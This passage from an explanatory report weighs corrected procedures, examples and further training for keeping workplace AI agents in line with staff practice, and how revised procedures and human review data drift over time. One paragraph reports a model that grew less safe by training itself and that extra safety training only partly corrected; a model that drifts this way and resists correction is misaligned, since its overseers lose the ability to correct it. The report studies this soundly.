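| Corrected procedure | Yes, they can read the rule and see what changed | Yes, by restoring the old wording |
| Examples | Partly, because they can read a case but not tell which features the agent will copy | Yes, by removing the example |
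| Further training | Only indirectly, by testing how the model behaves | Only by retraining it or returning to an older model, which also loses other lessons |

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that lasting, universal rules should be trained into the model, because a written rule helps only when the agent retrieves it. Training does have this advantage, but few workplace rules are so stable. Another weakness of training on logs, as *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) explains, is that small errors in copied behaviour add up over a long task. A single mistake can put the agent in a situation that the workers in the logs never faced.

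Further training may not fully remove a bad habit either. Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had become less safe by training itself, but its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

For most departures, it is best to start by giving the agent a corrected procedure. Examples suit cases where staff agree on the answer but cannot state the rule. Training makes most sense for skills such as asking good diagnostic questions, where mistakes do little harm and nobody can write down exactly what the expert does.

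### Will the new procedure go out of date?

Hollnagel's argument that nobody can prescribe work precisely also applies to a corrected procedure. Once the lender writes down the 30-day exception, the corrected procedure becomes its new work-as-imagined. The exception describes how staff worked when somebody studied them, and the agent will keep applying it after conditions change. Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, followed ten healthcare workarounds and found that some stayed stable while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously.

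The objection is correct, but it is a reason to keep revising the procedure. Beerepoot and van de Weerd accept that gaps between systems and work will always remain, so they recommend monitoring workarounds continuously. At BMO, more than a third of the cases outside the policy remained unsolved after the revision, which is still far better than failing all of them.

Revision depends on evidence of how people would work without the agent, and using the agent can gradually remove that evidence. Auditors at SF Express saw the agent's recommendation before deciding, so some may simply have agreed with it, and Zha and colleagues warn that this could have inflated the study's results. At the software company, even top performers followed more suggestions over time, leaving fewer original solutions for the next version to learn from. The lender could reduce this problem by having experienced staff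 decide a random sample of applications before they see the agent's answer. It would have to keep paying for that work, even in months when the staff and the agent always agree.
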